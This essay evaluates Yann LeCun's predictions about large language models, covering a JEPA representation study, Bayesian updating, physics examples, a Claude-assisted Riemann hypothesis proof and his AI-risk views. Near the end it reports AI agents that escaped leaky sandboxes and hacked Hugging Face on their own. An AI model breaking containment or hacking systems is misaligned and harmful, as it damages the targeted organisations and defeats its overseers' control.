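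To compute the measure, the researchers run 1,024 images through a vision model called DINOv2 and their captions through a text model. For each image, they list the ten other images that DINOv2 represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the text model represents most similarly. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists. Random lists would score about 0.01.

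| Text model | Parameters | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text JEPA, trained on different descriptions of the same image | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token model, trained on the same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |

The small JEPA beat an LLM about 660 times its size. The French technology site Numerama reported this as a sign that the JEPA has a better picture of the world, and Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, quoted an AI influencer saying that LeCun "had been right". The absolute difference is modest, since the JEPA shares about 1.8 of its ten neighbours with the vision model and Qwen about 1.5.

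The comparison with the next-token model of the same size is more informative, because both learned from the same texts. Balestriero and LeCun attribute the difference to how each method pairs those texts. Their JEPA learns to represent two descriptions of one image alike, so training favors keeping the scene and dropping the wording. A next-token model learns from the beginning of a document and its continuation, which also share an author and a style. On a smaller set of photographs with five captions each, the scene accounted for about 80% of the JEPA's representation and 61% of the next-token model's. After 21.6 million training samples, the JEPA matched what the next-token model reached after 900 million.

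However, training the JEPA required knowing which texts describe the same image, and for most of the training data, an image-captioning program had written two of the three descriptions. That program processes pictures with a network trained on images and text together, so some visual knowledge entered through the captions. When the researchers used only the original web text and a paraphrase made without looking at the picture, the score in a smaller experiment fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Results also varied between training runs. One run of the large JEPA, with a different setting, scored only 0.121, but the average of all four runs was 0.168, still above every LLM tested.

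In 2020 LeCun called GPT-3's knowledge "disconnected from the underlying reality", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the LLMs' scores. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with a vision model about fifteen times as often as expected by chance. In another test, the researchers used a published method to align the caption representations of a smaller LLM, Qwen3-8B, with DINOv2's image representations, without using information about which caption went with which image. The match was good enough to sort pictures into ten categories with 83.4% accuracy, against 86.0% for the JEPA and 10% for guessing. On a harder set of 100 categories, with five guesses allowed, the LLM fell well behind, scoring 47.6% against the JEPA's 64.4%. Representations that match a vision model's this closely are not disconnected from reality, even if they are less faithful than LeCun would like. Balestriero and LeCun call next-token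 prediction a "remarkably inefficient" route to such representations, which is a milder criticism than saying it can never produce them.

None of this tests understanding in the sense LeCun usually intends. A model can give two captions about dogs on beaches similar representations without being able to predict what a dog will do when someone throws a ball. A high score also does not make a system more capable in general. The 109-million-parameter JEPA turns text into representations and cannot hold a conversation or write a program. The paper's mathematical proof covers networks that compare two representations directly, and Balestriero and LeCun state that it does not extend to JEPAs used as world models.

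## How his predictions and choices fared afterwards

A surprise should change a person's beliefs by some amount, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the amount. The numbers here are invented. Someone gives LLMs a 10% chance of leading to human-level AI, which is odds of 1 to 9. A result then appears that is twice as likely if LLMs do lead there as it is if they don't. The rule is to multiply:

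odds afterwards = odds before × *P*(result, if LLMs lead to human-level AI) / *P*(result, if they don't)

The new odds are 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. Three independent results of that strength would raise it to 47%, or to only 7% for someone who had started at 1%.

A person can be surprised several times, update correctly each time and still think that LLMs are probably a dead end. How much they should update depends on how likely they thought each result was, and the best record of that is what they said in advance. LeCun doesn't usually state his views as probabilities, but two of his predictions were specific enough to check.

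### The object on the pushed table

LeCun made the first prediction on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, while arguing that a machine can't become intelligent "purely from text". His example was an object on a table, which obviously moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this, and concluded that a machine trained on text, "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", is "never going to learn about this".

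The premise was doubtful even then. Physics textbooks set exercises about a crate on the bed of an accelerating lorry, which is the same problem. Friction carries the object along as long as

*a* ≤ *μg*

where *a* is the acceleration of the table, *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared and *μ* measures the grip between the two surfaces. If *μ* is 0.4, the object stays in place up to an acceleration of about 3.9 metres per second squared and slides if the table jerks harder than that. A model could pick up the rule from such exercises, or from stories in which someone bumps a table and the drinks spill.

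In *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the pace of AI progress, Aschenbrenner (2024) listed the prediction among the sceptics' failures and wrote that GPT-4 "obviously does it with ease a year later". He stretched LeCun's claim to cover reasoning about physical interactions in general, and he reported no test to show that GPT-4 had succeeded.

Exchanges recorded in 2023 are more mixed. *A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research* (2023) includes ChatGPT's answers to questions about a vase in the middle of a round table one metre across. ChatGPT said that pushing the vase 51 centimetres in any direction would send it over the edge, and that a metal vase might survive the fall with dents. Both answers are sensible, but the questions were about pushing the vase, not the table.

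*Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023) describes a failure. A parent asks why a big toy truck, pushed off a table, lands further away than a small car. The chatbot answered that, given roughly the same force, the heavier truck has more momentum and therefore travels further. This is wrong, because a toy that leaves a table of height *h* at speed *v* lands at a distance of

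*d* = *v* × √(2*h*/*g*)

and its mass makes no difference. From a table 75 centimetres high, any toy leaving at one metre per second lands about 39 centimetres away, so the truck must have left the table faster. The paper traces such errors to the training text and suspects that they are not intrinsic to transformers. They do resemble the shallow knowledge that LeCun attributes to LLMs, but the question was much harder than the one he had said no text model would ever learn to answer.

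A defender of LeCun could object that the models had seen his example by then, since the answer, that the object moves with the table, was given on the podcast. The dates make this less likely for GPT-4, because OpenAI said that most of its training data ended in September 2021, four months before the interview. A more general safeguard is to change the question. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* did this with questions that GPT-2 had failed in a trial by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of LLMs. It put each question to a later version of GPT-3 in Marcus's exact words, then tried a similar question in case OpenAI had added the originals by hand, and found no sign that OpenAI had. For LeCun's example, one might ask about a cup on a tray or a dog on a sledge.

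The prediction quickly failed as a statement about every future text model. LeCun had picked the example as a clear case of something text can't teach, so its failure should have made him less sure of the general claim. Yet in March 2024 he still told Fridman that text lacks most of what babies learn, a version of the claim that no single example can refute.

### Solutions to new problems

In the spring of 2025, Alex Kantrowitz asked LeCun on the Big Technology Podcast why generative AI had absorbed so much knowledge without making discoveries. LeCun said LLMs were really good at retrieving what is known, not good at solving new problems posed to them, and "certainly not good at all" at asking the right questions. He expected that users might soon feel they had a PhD sitting next to them, but said they would actually have a system with "gigantic memory and retrieval ability", not one that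 can "invent solutions to new problems".

The Riemann hypothesis is among the hardest tests of problem-solving anyone could set. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and there was still no known answer to retrieve. It concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number *x* were prime with probability 1/ln(*x*), there would be about 78,627 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498. According to the hypothesis, however far one counts, the difference stays within roughly the square root of the limit (1,000 here) times a slowly growing factor.

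By October 2026 AI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Under the full hypothesis, certain zeros of a function that Riemann studied all lie on one line, and the weaker result puts them at most 3/8 away from it. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's LLM, had proved the full hypothesis and a generalised form of it. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community has since verified the proof, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

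Marcus has pointed to the guidance Alpöge gave Claude, and Alpöge's own account, quoted by Mowshowitz, partly supports him. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches from a simplified setting, and he led Claude to the right problem of the same shape. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." In his example, a known argument settles a related problem by using multiplicity, the number of times a root repeats, but the integers have no obvious equivalent. He and Claude tried to imitate it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum of length *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, so a sum of a million terms would need a chain of a thousand. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

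His guidance is a good reason not to say that Claude found the proof alone. It also fits what LeCun said about asking questions, since a person chose the problem and the starting point. But it doesn't mean that Claude only retrieved information, because the step that amazed Alpöge was new to him and he credits it to Claude.

LeCun can defend what he said by arguing that a model working with a proof checker is no longer a "pure" LLM, since in 2025 he limited his claim to LLMs "in their purest form". He can also point out that in Seoul, a month before the proof, he exempted mathematics and software, but that exemption amounts to giving up the 2025 prediction in those fields.

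Others also misjudged the mathematics. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof in 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s, though Mowshowitz cautions that many of them don't keep their numbers up to date. Unlike these forecasters, who only guessed at a date, LeCun had given a reason why this kind of system would not do such things.

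It is harder to say how much the proof should change LeCun's view of human-level AI. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, thinks the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test". LeCun could agree, but add that a computer can check a proof more easily than it can check whether a robot has behaved sensibly in someone's kitchen. On that view, LLMs might well prove great theorems and still never reach human-level AI. The ratio in Bayes' theorem would then be close to 1, so the proof would hardly change his view.

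But in 2025 he stated a different view, that LLMs could not invent solutions to new problems, and he made no exception for problems whose answers a computer can check. Someone who holds that view should expect the proof to be very unlikely, and should revise the view substantially when the proof appears.

### Robots, cars and cats

In September 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith said one of LeCun's claims had already been proved false. LeCun replied, "Nope. It's still true," and cited domestic robots, self-driving cars and house cats.

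He had already used these examples in the January 2022 interview, so he did not make them up to escape an awkward result. He said then that the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat, which has only about 800 million neurons. He also asked why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when a self-driving car can't learn to do it properly in millions of hours of simulated practice.

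The examples of robots and cars are a relevant reply when someone challenges his broad claim that today's methods don't produce machines able to cope with the physical world. They don't support his narrower claims about what an LLM can learn from text or whether it can solve a new problem, and using them to defend those claims changes the test. A robot's failure to clear a table is no evidence that an LLM doesn't know what happens to the plates when someone pushes the table.

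Household robots and driverless cars are also imperfect tests of the broad claim. A household robot can fail because of its hands, its sensors or a shortage of training data, even if its software predicts fairly well how objects behave. The verdict on cars depends largely on the standard used. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only within set areas. LeCun told Kantrowitz that "level five" cars, which could drive anywhere without human help, still didn't exist, and that the last few per cent of reliability were the hard part. By that standard he is still right, and the robots he described in Seoul in October still struggled with chores a ten-year-old can do. But driverless taxis are not LLMs, so neither their progress nor their limits are much evidence about LLMs in particular.

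### His dates

LeCun might have moved his dates for human-level AI earlier if the success of LLMs had changed his mind about where they lead. In 2022 he called learning predictive models of the world the big challenge "for the next decade". He put basic physics first on his list of problems and joked that whatever sets humans apart from other animals was number 634.

In the 2025 interview with Kantrowitz, LeCun was firmer about LLMs than about his own approach. He said there was "absolutely no way" that scaling up LLMs would produce human-level AI within two years, and that getting his own approach to work "may take years". In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, he reportedly said LLMs had five years left.

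These statements cover different subjects. The decade was for a research problem, the two years were for one route to human-level AI, and the five years were for LLMs rather than for the arrival of human-level AI. In none of them does LeCun treat the success of LLMs as bringing human-level AI closer. The two-year forecast runs until the spring of 2027. Even if it holds, it will be weak evidence that LLMs can't lead to human-level AI, because many people who expect them to would allow more time.

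### From Meta to AMI Labs

At Meta, LeCun's laboratory had a world-model project, known internally as AMI, which Mark Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, supported. In 2025 Zuckerberg set up a new group, TBD Lab, between the research laboratory and the team behind Meta's Llama models. French Tech Journal reported from VivaTech that the researchers were drawn into work on the new group's short-term goals, and that there was talk of restricting what they could publish.

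French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* adds two reasons for his departure. Meta had turned to catching up on LLMs, driven by people who believed that scaling them would lead to artificial general intelligence. The bigger reason was that LeCun sees uses for world models in power plants, pharmaceutical manufacturing and industrial process control, and Meta doesn't sell to those customers.

AMI Labs, which has raised about $1 billion, is his attempt to serve that market. Its headquarters are in Paris, with offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. About 40% of its investors are European, 33% American and 27% Asian. It has avoided the US west coast and China, which LeCun described as "by design for now".

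LeCun would have been unlikely to start AMI if he had come to think that LLMs would probably reach human-level AI, so the move is decent evidence that his doubts about them were sincere at the end of 2025. It also gives him a reason to keep those doubts, because AMI's appeal to investors depends partly on LLMs falling short. His statements since then therefore deserve somewhat less trust. This concern applies less to what he said in his last year at Meta, when his opinion of LLMs ran against his employer's plans.

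LeCun told Fridman in 2022 that he didn't mind if other researchers took five or ten years to see that he was right, because it had happened before. In the mid-2000s, image data sets were so small that methods with more hand engineering beat his convolutional networks. Larger data sets later reversed the result. That experience gives him some reason to be patient when he is in the minority, but it is an odd precedent for someone who doubts scaling.

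### Risk

LeCun's view of the danger from AI has changed least. In 2023 he told TIME that current systems posed no threat to humanity's survival. He compared future AI to the jet airliner, which took decades of careful engineering to make safe, and proposed building systems with fixed objectives so that they could not act outside their guardrails. TIME's editors added that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error that made airliners safe.

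LeCun attributed his disagreement with Hinton partly to Hinton's higher opinion of LLMs and of where they might lead. He also saw no link between being intelligent and wanting to take over. He thought the desire to dominate had evolved in social species, and said that orangutans are smart but don't have it.

If LLMs turn out to be more capable than LeCun thought, he has less reason to say that they are too weak to be dangerous, but his argument about motives is unaffected. He could think much more highly of LLMs without worrying more, so his calm about risk is weak evidence of what he thinks they can do.

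In March 2024 LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that concentration of power through proprietary AI was a much bigger danger than everything else. This opinion suited Meta, which was giving its models away. Speaking generally, he had admitted to TIME, "There's no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent." He added that the job also let him see how people in the company behaved.

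Forlini (2026) interviewed LeCun for *Fortune* after he had left, under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The headline combines two answers. LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and his "zero concerns" were about a recent run of incidents with rogue AI agents. In one, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. He said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed the people who built "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

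Bad containment may well explain how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain how they could carry out a hack. In 2025 LeCun told Kantrowitz that nobody had any idea how to build agentic systems, which take a series of actions towards a goal, except by having them repeat plans from their training. Perhaps the agents did piece together known methods of attack, but in the *Fortune* interview he treated them as competent enough to do what they were told, and criticized their makers.

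In Seoul on 12 October, he again compared AI to a jet, saying that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet, according to Park. He also argued that AI improves gradually, in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule over people. He still maintained that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity.
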